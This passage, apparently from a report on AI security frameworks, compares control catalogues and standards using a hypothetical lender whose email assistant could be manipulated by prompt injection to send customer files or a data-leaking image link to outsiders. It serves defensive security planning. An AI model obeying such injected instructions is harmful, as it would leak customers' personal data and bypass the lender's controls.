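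The weakness of CoSAI's approach is that it describes only two main personas, the Model Creator and the Model Consumer. A firm that buys a finished chatbot and a lender that builds its own agent on a rented model are both Model Consumers, although the lender has much more security work to do. CSA's five roles would distinguish between the two.

### From threats to controls in the AI Exchange

OWASP's AI Exchange sorts threats by how and when an attacker acts. One chapter covers attacks through a system's inputs, including prompt injection and copying a model through queries. Another covers attacks during development, such as poisoning, and a third covers conventional attacks on the running system, such as stealing the model directly or altering the documents it retrieves. Each of these chapters lists countermeasures alongside the threats. A separate chapter covers governance, limits on data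 and limits on unwanted behaviour, which help against many threats.

The lender could derive its controls like this:

1. It trains no model, so it leaves the threats to development with its supplier and asks the supplier about them.
2. Its assistant reads mail from outsiders, so prompt injection applies, along with the controls listed for it.
3. The assistant retrieves customer files, so the lender adds the threats to what OWASP calls augmentation data, meaning material that a system adds to a prompt. Someone could steal this material or plant text in it.
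4. The controls so far will sometimes fail, so the lender turns to the general controls that limit what the model can do when it misbehaves.

With this method the lender knows why it has each control, and it can drop one when the threat behind it disappears. But the method depends on a complete list of threats. If the lender leaves the search index off the list, nobody will look up the controls for protecting it. With the matrix, someone would at least have to go through the objectives on data access and write something beside each.

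OWASP also revises the Exchange continuously, so a statement that the lender follows the Exchange's advice needs a date, just as a claim about the matrix needs a version number.

### The AI Security Verification Standard

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, on subjects from training data to monitoring. The stable version is 1.0, and the project is working on version 1.01. OWASP modelled it on its established standard for verifying web applications, and wants people to be able to implement and test every requirement. AISVS deliberately leaves out governance and risk assessment methods.

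Requirement C9.4.3 is typical: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An assessor can ask for the schedule and check the logs to see whether the lender replaced the assistant's credentials on the stated dates. The answer is clearly yes or no, which makes it easier for two assessors to agree. However, replacing the credentials once every ten years would also satisfy the wording, so a testable requirement may still permit a weak control.

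Every requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for all AI systems. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most systems in real use. Level 3 is for systems that need protection against sophisticated attacks. The lender is a regulated company that processes personal data, so it fits OWASP's examples for both level 2 (systems that process personal data) and level 3 (regulated industries). It has to choose between them according to its own risk, so readers learn little from a claim that it "meets AISVS" unless the lender states the level.

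OWASP recommends including the version in every reference, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3", because identifiers may change. It locks each published version, so an old reference still leads to the text that the assessor used. A companion wiki explains which attacks each requirement addresses, how to verify it, and how mature the available tools are. The information on tools helps a buyer judge whether a supplier that fails a requirement has been careless or lacks a good tool.

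### Two newer documents for agents

OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. It intends the standard to extend its guidance on agents towards runtime enforcement, where software checks an agent's actions while the agent is working. AISVS, by contrast, helps an assessor examine a system. For the lender, a runtime check could stop an email when the assistant tried to send it, as the mail gateway does.

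A month earlier, the Open Secure AI Alliance had introduced its SAFE guidelines at Black Hat, a large security conference. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) describes them as a framework for safer deployment of AI in companies. The alliance published them alongside open tools for securing agents, reasoning that companies can inspect open defences for themselves. Neither document has been in use long enough to show how well it works.

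### One safeguard in each catalogue

The lender's gateway rule limits what the assistant's mail tool may do. All the catalogues support limits on an agent's tools, but only some cover limits on who the agent can email.

The closest objective in the AI Controls Matrix is IAM-18, Agent Access Restriction, which limits agents to the tools and plug-ins they need for the task. The Cloud Security Alliance asks all roles to list the tools and rank them by the risk and sensitivity of what they can access. It also asks application and platform providers to provide ways to restrict tools or particular tool capabilities. AIS-11, on boundaries, overlaps with IAM-18.

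The Risk Map's Agent Permissions control calls for giving agents the fewest possible tools and actions, and for permissions that adapt to what the user has asked for. The AI Exchange covers agent permissions under limits on unwanted behaviour, which OWASP advises enforcing outside the model.

AISVS goes into the most detail. The control inventory in a March 2026 draft (*付録 D*, or Appendix D, in the Japanese edition) includes authorising an agent's actions by tool, parameters, resources and data scope, and enforcing policy in the application so that the model's output cannot bypass it. Version 1.0 came later and may number or word these controls differently.

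| Catalogue | What the lender would have to do | Who must act | Could an assessor say pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix, IAM-18 | Restrict the assistant to the tools its task requires | All roles, with extra duties for application and platform providers | Yes on policies, credentials and logs; the listed steps do not test whether the tools are the fewest possible |
| AI Controls Matrix, AIS-11 | Set boundaries for the assistant | All roles | Yes on whether boundaries exist and work, but not on whether they are narrow enough |
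| CoSAI Risk Map, Agent Permissions | Minimise tools and actions, and adapt permissions to each request | The lender, as Model Consumer | Only after someone defines what "minimise" means |
| AI Exchange | Limit what a deceived assistant can do, outside the model | Whoever is responsible for the system | No, because it is guidance |
| AISVS, draft inventory | Authorise actions by tool, parameters, resources and data | The lender, or a supplier if the contract says so | Yes, by attempting forbidden actions |

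Suppose the lender switches off its gateway rule and asks an auditor to assess the assistant against the matrix. For AIS-11, the Cloud Security Alliance tells the auditor to request a list of the interfaces the agent can call and the actions it may perform. The lender lists searching customer files, reading the mailbox and sending email, and the auditor confirms that technical barriers keep the agent within this list. For IAM-18, the auditor mainly checks which staff can configure the agent, how the lender stores the agent's credentials and whether someone reviews the logs. The lender could pass all these checks while the assistant could still email bank statements to anyone. Even a strict reading of the specification would not force the lender to remove the mail tool, because the assistant needs it.

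The draft inventory for AISVS handles this better because an email's recipient is a parameter of the mail tool. An assessor could tell the assistant to email an outside address and check whether the message leaves. If the lender's policy forbids such addresses, the lender would pass with its gateway rule and fail without it. Because the lender sets its own policy, the test shows that the rule works but not that it is the right rule.

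Limits on data could also help with the dishonest customer, whom the gateway does not stop. If the assistant's permissions adapted to each message, as the Risk Map recommends, it could open only the file of the customer it was answering. The matrix offers part of this under IAM-16, where CSA suggests basing an agent's access to information on the user's credentials. That would stop a loan officer from reading a colleague's files through the assistant. This approach fits incoming mail less well, because the assistant answers routine messages without a loan officer, and the lender would first need a reliable way to tell which customer had written.

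The AISVS wording for this safeguard would be the most useful to the lender's engineers, but the matrix would be more useful in negotiations with suppliers because it assigns duties to each company.

### Is a leaky filter a control?

If the lender adds a filter that scans incoming email for hidden instructions and blocks whatever looks malicious, the filter won't catch everything. Someone could therefore object that "filter malicious prompts" describes a hoped-for result and isn't a control.

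The filter is a control under the definition used so far, because a control, like a lock or a spam filter, has to reduce a risk but need not eliminate it. Whether the filter meets a control objective depends on how the objective is worded. It can meet "reduce the number of malicious instructions that reach the model" but not "no malicious instruction reaches the model", an objective the organisation would fail at the first successful attack.

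In its input validation control, AIS-09, CSA asks companies to validate, filter, modify or block input "as necessary" and according to their own policies. Auditors check that the company updates its defences, commissions attacks on its own system and monitors how well the filter works. The guidelines set no minimum success rate, so a filter that stopped half of all attacks could pass.

AIS-15 has the opposite difficulty. It calls for mechanisms that enable the model to "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from data and from the system's own instructions. If the NCSC is right that the technology has no such distinction built in, nobody can fully meet this requirement, and every company fails on a strict reading. In practice, auditors look for special markers around the user's text, structured message formats and similar techniques. On a lenient reading, a company passes if it can show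 some markers in its prompts, even though none of these techniques guarantees that the model will make the distinction.

The usual argument for imperfect filters is defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that an attack has to get past all of them. SC Media regards filtering documents after retrieval as an additional layer, not the main control. For tools, it recommends granting the minimum access each task needs and enforcing that limit where the tools connect to the system, without relying on the model to refuse. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted by OWASP, similarly says the task is to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts".

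This is a good answer, but the arithmetic is easy to get wrong. If the lender's filter catches 90% of malicious emails, adding a second filter that also catches 90% would reduce the share that gets through from 10% to 1%, but only if the two fail independently. If both rely on similar models, they may miss the same emails, and in the worst case the share stays at 10%. Attackers can also try again. If each email has a 10% chance of passing the first filter, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and it is higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

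Unlike the other layers, the gateway makes decisions that do not depend on how persuasive the text is. If the lender has configured it correctly and keeps its list of approved addresses accurate, it will block every reply to an unapproved address, however many emails a fraudster sends. One firm limit like this protects against the fraudster better than several extra filters.

A layer of defence gives no protection against an attack that bypasses it. The lender should therefore count its layers separately for each route an attacker could take, because a total of two could be accurate even if the route that most needs a second layer has only one. The filter and the gateway both protect against a stranger who wants files sent to an outside address. Only the filter protects against a dishonest customer with an approved address, unless the lender also restricts which files the assistant can open.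 The filter is also the only protection against an email that makes the assistant put a data-leaking image link into a summary, unless the program that displays summaries blocks outside images.

The filter's placement also matters. Under AIS-11, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) advises application providers specifically only to use guards such as prompt filtering and rate limits at the user interface, and to hold AI components to the same boundaries as other services. The fraudster's email arrives through the mailbox, so a filter on the loan officers' screen would miss it. CSA's guidance on input validation does cover all sources of input, so a lender that read both entries would put the filter where it checks incoming email.

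The lender could set a measurable objective so that an assessor can pass or fail the filter. For example, the filter must block at least 95% of test attacks its developers have not seen, and the security team must repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. The lender should also limit how many legitimate letters the filter may block, because the filter could otherwise reach 95% by rejecting most mail. A pass would show only how the filter performed on those attacks, so it would not be a reason to give the assistant access to more files.

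## General security frameworks extended to AI

The lender's mail gateway is an ordinary email control, and companies were restricting outgoing mail long before they had AI assistants. This suggests that organisations can also build AI controls by taking a security framework written for all computer systems and working out what AI changes. NIST has done most of this work, starting from three of its own general documents.

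| Document | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 | 106 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories, under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover | PR.AA-01: the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware |
| SP 800-53 | A catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and control enhancements in 20 families | AC-06, Least Privilege: give people and programs only the access they need |
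| AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) | Advice on AI risks of all kinds, including unfair or unreliable results, under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage | Work out whom an AI system could harm before using it |

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) describes the outcomes an organisation should achieve but not how to achieve them, so they work like control objectives. SP 800-53 is more specific and lists controls that assessors can test. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is the only one of the three about AI, but security is a small part of it. A framework for financial firms builds on the AI RMF, while NIST's security guidance for AI mainly extends the CSF and SP 800-53.

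### The Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes what AI changes about each of the 106 CSF outcomes. The preliminary draft has three focus areas: protecting an organisation's own AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cyber defence ("Defend"), and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). The lender's assistant falls mainly under Secure, but Thwart also matters to the lender because fraudsters can use AI to write more convincing emails.

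Every outcome has a proposed priority in each focus area: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational". Megas and colleagues say that setting these priorities is subjective and based on observations in the field and expert judgement. The numbers indicate how soon an organisation might want to address an outcome, not how difficult it is.

PR.AA-01, which covers identities and credentials, shows how this works. The table follows slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) but omits the additional text on agents that NIST was only proposing.

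| Focus area | Priority | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | AI systems may need their own accounts, and the organisation must be able to trace actions to them |
| Defend | 2 | AI can flag unusual logins; AI agents used for defence also need traceable identities |
| Thwart | 1 | Standard practices apply, but they matter more because AI makes it easier to gain access to credentials |

The row also lists 14 related controls from SP 800-53. For the lender, the outcome means that only the assistant should use its service account. If a nightly backup program used the same account, the logs would not show which of the two had opened a customer's file. However, the lender could fully meet this outcome and the assistant could still email bank statements to a stranger, although the logs would correctly list it as the sender.

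The priorities are the weakest part of the draft. Under Secure, the outcome on legal, regulatory and contractual requirements has priority 3, although a regulated lender would probably put it near the top. Megas and colleagues warn that "foundational" does not mean low, but a manager setting a budget could easily read it that way. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for an April working session, NIST said it would prefer to drop the priorities. It argued that they vary by sector, may conflict with those in other CSF profiles, and will quickly become outdated. It also worried that giving an outcome the lowest priority could make it harder for a security team to justify spending on that outcome, even if the team's organisation considers it critical.

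NIST says that priorities are optional in a profile, although a profile is usually described as a prioritised version of a general framework. Its profiles for satellite networks and for positioning and timing services have none. With a profile that has no priorities, the lender would still get commentary on each outcome, but it would have to decide for itself where to start. NIST also considered replacing the priorities with a rating of how far AI changes each outcome. That would have suited the lender better, because it already has controls for many of the outcomes and mainly needs to know which ones to revisit.

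### What readers said, and where the draft stands

For many outcomes, the draft's only guidance is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Rasmussen, a security practitioner who sent NIST a public comment, counted 151 occurrences of the phrase. The draft has 318 entries, one for each of 106 outcomes in three focus areas, and some contain the phrase twice, so it appears in fewer than half of them. Other commenters found the phrase ambiguous and thought it could hide places where AI does change the risk. NIST would prefer "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". This is clearer about what the drafters looked for, but under NIST's preferred definition of the phrase, an organisation's existing cybersecurity activities are still sufficient for AI systems, within acceptable risk, so the new wording could hide the same places.

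Rasmussen also asked NIST to label each entry as meant for companies that buy AI or companies that develop it. The labels would help the lender skip advice on training models, as the roles in CSA's matrix do.

NIST held one workshop before writing the draft and another after publishing it. *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) covers the first, held in April 2025 to discuss a concept paper. According to NIST's slides, readers of the paper confirmed the need for guidelines and agreed that the CSF was the right starting point. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) covers the second, held in January 2026. That workshop's themes included governance, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, the need for consistent terms, and whether the profile would stay stable over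 time.

Some of the requests conflict. NIST reports that participants in the January workshop asked it to avoid guidelines so specific that they would soon be out of date, but also wanted use cases, illustrative examples and more material on agents. NIST proposes a compromise in a second essay, its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a session in May. It would add guidance on agents only to the outcomes that agents affect most, without a separate section on them. Its suggestions include transaction limits, explicit authorisation for sensitive operations, and checks before an agent calls a tool. The lender's gateway would fit under these, although NIST doesn't mention email recipients.

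The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST received more than 1,400 comments. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The next version will be what NIST calls the initial public draft, so the final profile is at least two versions away. A company that cites the profile now is citing a preliminary draft whose priorities may disappear from later versions.

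### How an overlay adjusts a control

The profile tells an organisation which results to aim for. NIST's overlays are more practical and start from the controls in SP 800-53. NIST (2026) published an outline of the first overlay in January, for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies things from past data. NIST builds an overlay in three steps:

1. It takes the attacks and mitigations in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and maps them to SP 800-53 controls.
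2. It marks the controls that an organisation should already have. For this it assumes the "moderate baseline", a standard selection for systems whose failure would do serious harm.
3. It tailors the controls to a particular use. It can reword the requirement, set a parameter (a blank that SP 800-53 leaves for organisations to fill in) or add to the discussion, the explanatory text under each control.

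The outline covers two uses of AI. In one, a company uses sensor data to predict when its machines will need repair. In the other, an employer uses a model to screen job applicants' CVs, so an attacker can send the model any input. Three of the outline's entries show the results of tailoring.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What NIST adds |
|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Yes | The control also applies to AI agents and other programs; organisations should consider separate identities for training, running and monitoring a model |
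| RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | Yes | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | No | Stop users from extracting information about the model or its training data through the application, and test for this |

The number in brackets marks an enhancement, an additional requirement that strengthens a base control. Six of the outline's 11 worked examples are enhancements outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that had implemented the whole baseline would still have new work to do.

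The tailoring is light. All 11 examples add to the discussion, but only RA-05 sets a parameter, and none changes a requirement's wording. In SP 800-53, the discussion explains a control but is not binding. An auditor who tested only the requirement for AC-06 would therefore do much the same as before, and could check access to the lender's file server without looking at the assistant's search index.

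SC-07(10) is the closest of the examples to the lender's gateway. NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents, but it could use the same control in one. The requirement to prevent exfiltration could stay as it is, but the discussion would have to list the mail tool as a way for data to leave. The lender could set the parameter to require a test of the gateway whenever the supplier changes the model.

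The outline names 48 more controls that NIST might include. Some, such as input validation and output filtering, clearly relate to AI. Others, such as automatic voltage controls for power equipment, fit poorly with NIST's aim of listing only controls that address specific risks of using predictive AI.

### Five uses, and a late first draft

NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant based on a language model
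- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- developing AI systems

The lender would need the overlays for generative AI and for a single agent, and NIST intends organisations to combine overlays in this way. If the lender also used a model to score loan applications, the predictive AI overlay would apply too, because NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives credit underwriting as an example of predictive AI.

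The overlay for agents comes last in NIST's planned order. It will draw on more than 500 responses that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received to its request for information about agent security. In January, NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated on 20 October and lists nothing newer than the January outline. NIST therefore appears to have missed the June date, and the lender's assistant will probably be in use well before the overlay that fits it best is available.

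Another difficulty for the lender is that it built its controls on ISO/IEC 27001, while the overlays assume the moderate baseline of SP 800-53. It would first have to compare the two to find which assumed controls it lacks. NIST has a method for recording such comparisons, but the extra work would make starting from a familiar framework less convenient.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, also extends an existing catalogue, the CIS Controls, a prioritised set of general safeguards. Its companion guides explain how to apply the controls to a particular technology, such as cloud services. CIS announced a partnership with the security companies Astrix and Cequence to write guides for AI agents and for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. A companion guide suits a smaller firm that already follows the CIS Controls and would find SP 800-53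 too large.

### From COSAiS to COSIS

NIST originally called the overlay project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) because of a White House executive order issued on 29 September. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI".

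The new name does not change what the overlays cover. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. A program that sorts CVs is therefore now "predictive SI". But in the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds, so someone who sees only the project's title could badly misjudge its subject.

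NIST did not change documents it had already published, so the Cyber SI Profile page offers a draft called the Cyber AI Profile. Anyone searching for the overlays has to try both names. Giella found that other federal agencies also mix the two terms, while California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The lender should cite the report number, such as IR 8596, in its own records because the number stayed the same.

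### Why extend an old framework?

AI systems run on ordinary infrastructure. The lender's index is a database, its mail tool sends ordinary email, and its service account has a password or key like any other. Someone who steals that password can use the account without fooling the model. The older controls are therefore necessary, but this does not show that they are sufficient.

Supporters of extension also argue that many losses come through ordinary weaknesses. NIST states in its slides that the controls for AI systems will "largely be similar to those required for any type of software", but this is an expert judgement given without incident figures. The records behind OWASP's 2026 list are consistent with it, because prompt injection did not make the top ten on incidents alone. However, those records measure published flaws better than losses. Zenity's attack on a customer service agent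 is more informative. It began with an injection, a new kind of attack, but it did so much damage because the agent had been given too much access, which is a long-standing security mistake.

The best argument for extending a general security framework to AI is that existing controls already have owners and tests. Organisations that use SP 800-53 can rely on NIST's published assessment procedures and on staff who know them. Whoever does a lender's yearly supplier review can add the model supplier to the list. If the lender adopted CSA's matrix, it would first have to find owners for 247 objectives. According to NIST, contributors to the Cyber AI Profile felt strongly that it should build on what exists.

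But a familiar test can pass without covering the AI system. The lender's test of role-based access on its file server would pass even if the assistant showed loan officers their colleagues' files. The control's owner therefore has to know about the search index and extend the test to it.

### Instructions, patches and weights

Many older controls rely on software separating instructions from data, which language models cannot do reliably. The January outline shows how an extended framework can keep this assumption. Under SI-03(08), which concerns unauthorised commands, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. The NCSC argued in *Prompt injection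 is not SQL injection* that a language model offers no such separation. NIST's advice is reasonable for a predictive model that reads sensor values. It would be misleading if NIST copied it into the overlay for generative AI, or if an employer followed it when using a language model to screen CVs.

Other old controls, however, don't depend on the model understanding anything. Least privilege, approval steps and limits on outgoing mail work the same way whether or not someone has deceived the assistant. NIST's May essay takes this approach and recommends treating all external content as untrusted and checking tool calls before they run. This answers the objection in the case of the fraudster who wants files sent to an outside address. It is less convincing for the dishonest customer, because an ordinary access check would allow the transfer when the account, file and address are all permitted.

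Another objection is that nobody can patch learned behaviour like code. When a scanner finds a flaw in a mail server, the owner installs the supplier's update and scans again to confirm that the flaw is gone. Megas and colleagues acknowledge that AI vulnerabilities are harder to predict, diagnose and verify, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data. Retraining might make an attack less likely without ruling it out, and might also change satisfactory behaviour.

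Security teams do have experience with systems they cannot patch, such as old industrial machines, which they isolate and monitor. The overlay's additions to RA-05 and to CM-04, the control on analysing the impact of changes, also help because they prompt organisations to reassess a model when it or its configuration changes. Neither establishes when the lender can close a case, so the lender will have to set its own threshold, such as the share of test attacks that its filter must block, and decide who accepts the remaining risk. It can add both to an old framework.

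Commenters on the profile also argued that model weights are prone to theft and need more than standard controls. NIST replied in the April essay that encrypting weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. That is right for someone who copies the file, but encryption doesn't stop someone from imitating the model by sending it thousands of queries, which requires no access to the file. SC-07(10) is a better answer to that threat because NIST's added text covers information that leaks through normal use of the application. The lender holds no weights, so for now this is a question for its supplier.

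In each of these replies the control keeps its name, but meeting it requires different work. Whether the control is extended to AI in practice therefore depends on where NIST puts the new instructions. If they appear only in a control's discussion section, organisations can keep passing their old tests, whereas a new requirement or parameter would force the tests to change. NIST has left this open by asking reviewers whether the overlays should include controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

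## Formal standards and the force of voluntary guidance

NIST decides on its final texts itself, but a formal standard needs the votes of national standards bodies. These bodies aim for consensus, which in standards work means that no important interest group keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees.

### What makes a standard formal

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that work together, have members in 34 countries. Their draft security standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), explains that every member must adopt a finished European Standard as a national standard without changing it. The third European standards organisation, ETSI, also sets deadlines for national bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any standard that conflicted with its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known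 as EN 304 223. OWASP cannot require other publishers to adopt its guidance or withdraw their own.

CEN and CENELEC members normally comment and vote on a draft in an "enquiry", then hold a formal vote on the revised text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exception for AI. If the enquiry result is positive, the organisations can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. This saves months, but an error that a country spots during the enquiry may still appear in the first edition.

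Formal standards are usually slow to develop. The committee for ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI, started work in 2022, and ISO/IEC (2026) published the standard on 14 October 2026. OWASP published all three editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications during that period.

Reading them can also be expensive. DIN, the German standards body, charged at least 233.60 euros for the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity costs at least 149.80 euros, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page, so even people who only want to comment on it may have to pay. ETSI's standards and the AI Exchange are free.

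A vote by national bodies doesn't guarantee an open process either. The EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigated the "inclusiveness" and transparency of AI standard-setting, and in November 2026 she asked the European Commission for improvements (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

A document's wording determines whether anyone can certify conformity with it. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An assessor cannot certify conformity with a document that only informs and advises, such as a threat list, because it sets no requirements.

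| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Can an outsider check conformity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published December 2023 | Yes, accredited bodies certify organisations |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks on AI systems | Published October 2026 | No, it is guidance |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security for AI | Adopted December 2025 | Yes, ETSI has a companion specification for assessments |
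| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity under the EU AI Act | Draft, after an enquiry in mid-2026 | Not yet |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the EU AI Act | In use since October 2026 | Yes, it contains requirements |

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same outline as ISO/IEC 27001, so the lender would recognise it. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The lender would decide which AI systems its management system covers (clause 4), and its directors would adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5). Planning (clause 6) includes a risk assessment and, for systems that could seriously affect people, an assessment of that impact. The lender would then provide competent staff and documentation (clause 7), carry out its plans (clause 8), check the results through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews (clause 9), and correct what went wrong (clause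 10).

The standard's 38 controls are in Annex A. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes three further annexes, which give advice on implementing the controls, list sources of risk such as a model's gradual loss of accuracy, and discuss particular sectors. A certificate typically lasts three years, with annual audits, and covers the organisation's processes rather than any one AI system.

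The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act. According to its *General FAQ*, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new European standard, which became EN 18286. A lender certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could reuse much of its paperwork but would still have to compare it with the Act.

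### Guidance from ISO and a baseline from ETSI

ISO/IEC 27090 is closer to OWASP's material. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page describing the attack, the harm it can do, and how to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps the attacks to life-cycle stages and the assets they affect.

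IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and largely ignoring accidents and insiders. This matters to the lender, because a loan officer who gets a colleague's file through the assistant is an insider and may not realise he has bypassed a restriction.

ETSI EN 304 223 sets out requirements and recommendations under 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of data and models. It began as a British initiative, and techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that it builds on the UK government's code of practice and on guidelines from the NCSC and its US counterpart, CISA. The text still refers to "the voluntary Code" to justify one of its definitions. ETSI published a technical specification with the same 13 principles in April 2025 (ETSI, 2025). SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing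 AI* reports that national standards organisations then voted to approve the European Standard.

In ETSI's terms, the lender is a Developer because it built the assistant, a System Operator because it runs it, and a Data Custodian because it controls access to the customer files. Under provision 5.1.2-6, it has to limit the assistant's permissions on other systems to what the assistant needs to function, and assess the risks of those permissions. The assistant needs to send email, but not to strangers, so an assessor could reasonably ask for something like the gateway rule. The provision does not mention recipients, however, so a more lenient assessor might pass the assistant without the rule, as under IAM-18 in CSA's matrix.

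### Cybersecurity under the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The EU postponed this duty in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Dhiman, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery.

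Assessing creditworthiness is on the list. If the lender operates in the EU, an assistant that only answers routine letters is probably not high-risk, even though a lender owns it. If loan officers started asking it to rate applicants' ability to repay, it could become high-risk without any change to its software. The lender would then be the "provider" and have most of the duties, because it developed the system and uses it under its own name.

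The draft standard for this article, prEN 18282, covers data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs crafted to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. It uses "control" in an unusually narrow sense, to mean limiting or managing the consequences of an attack. The lender's mail gateway is a control in this sense because it contains the damage after someone has deceived the model. A filter that stops malicious emails from reaching the model would count as prevention.

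The section on generative AI is only about a page long and lacks the five-part structure of the others. As a result, the lender may find less detail on prompt injection than on poisoning, even though it trains no model. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers may use another measure if they justify this in their documentation. This flexibility is sensible while the technology is immature, but two assessors could disagree about what was attainable.

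CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft cybersecurity standard to national members for enquiry in May 2026, and German readers could comment until 15 July. Once the standard is published, the Commission will have to review it before it has legal effect. That review took about three months for EN 18286. If it takes as long for the cybersecurity standard, CEN and CENELEC will have to publish the standard by early September 2027 for it to have legal effect before the first high-risk duties apply that December.

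### How OWASP's text reached the committees

Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange, originally brought its material into European standardisation as a Dutch representative in the working group on AI cybersecurity. Some members did not take OWASP seriously because it was not an official standards organisation. In *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, van der Veer (2024) told OWASP's board that the European countries had voted to accept it as a liaison partner. This status costs about 700 dollars a year per working group and lets OWASP read the group's documents, attend its meetings and propose text, though he does not mention a right to vote.

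His stated reasons were to make AI more secure and to give OWASP "great exposure". Van der Veer (2025) later reported to the board, in *OWASP's role in standardization*, that OWASP had successfully contributed its framework to both ISO/IEC 27090 and the European draft. OWASP now says on the AI Exchange website that the guide "shaped" both documents.

The standards bodies confirm less than this. The foreword of prEN 18282 names the committee, the working group and the Commission's request, but not OWASP. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC 27090 names only its committee. These omissions are weak evidence against a contribution from OWASP, because van der Veer offered the material free of copyright and without requiring attribution. Separately, the *Rob van der Veer* page on the website of his employer, Software Improvement Group, describes him as an elected co-editor of the European draft, which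 suggests that he had influence. An editor has more say over the wording than an outside contributor, although he still has to satisfy the committee.

It is harder to establish how much of OWASP's text survived. Van der Veer reported in February 2025 that the European draft had gone out for consultation, but the version for the public enquiry is dated May 2026, so the committee had 15 months to rewrite it. Anyone who buys the final standards could compare them with old versions of the AI Exchange, which are in a public repository. OWASP's claim to have contributed is credible, but until someone makes that comparison, the only evidence of how much it contributed is its own account.

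ETSI gives OWASP's AI Exchange its clearest official acknowledgement, listing it among the references for EN 304 223 and pointing readers to it under at least the first nine principles. But these references are "informative", so a company can conform to the standard without following them. OWASP's advice becomes a requirement only where ETSI has written it into a provision.

### How a voluntary document comes to bind

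If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal and a company follows it, authorities must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. EU law calls this a presumption of conformity. Authorities can still challenge it, but they have to prove their case. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that chooses its own method has the extra work of showing that the method meets the law.

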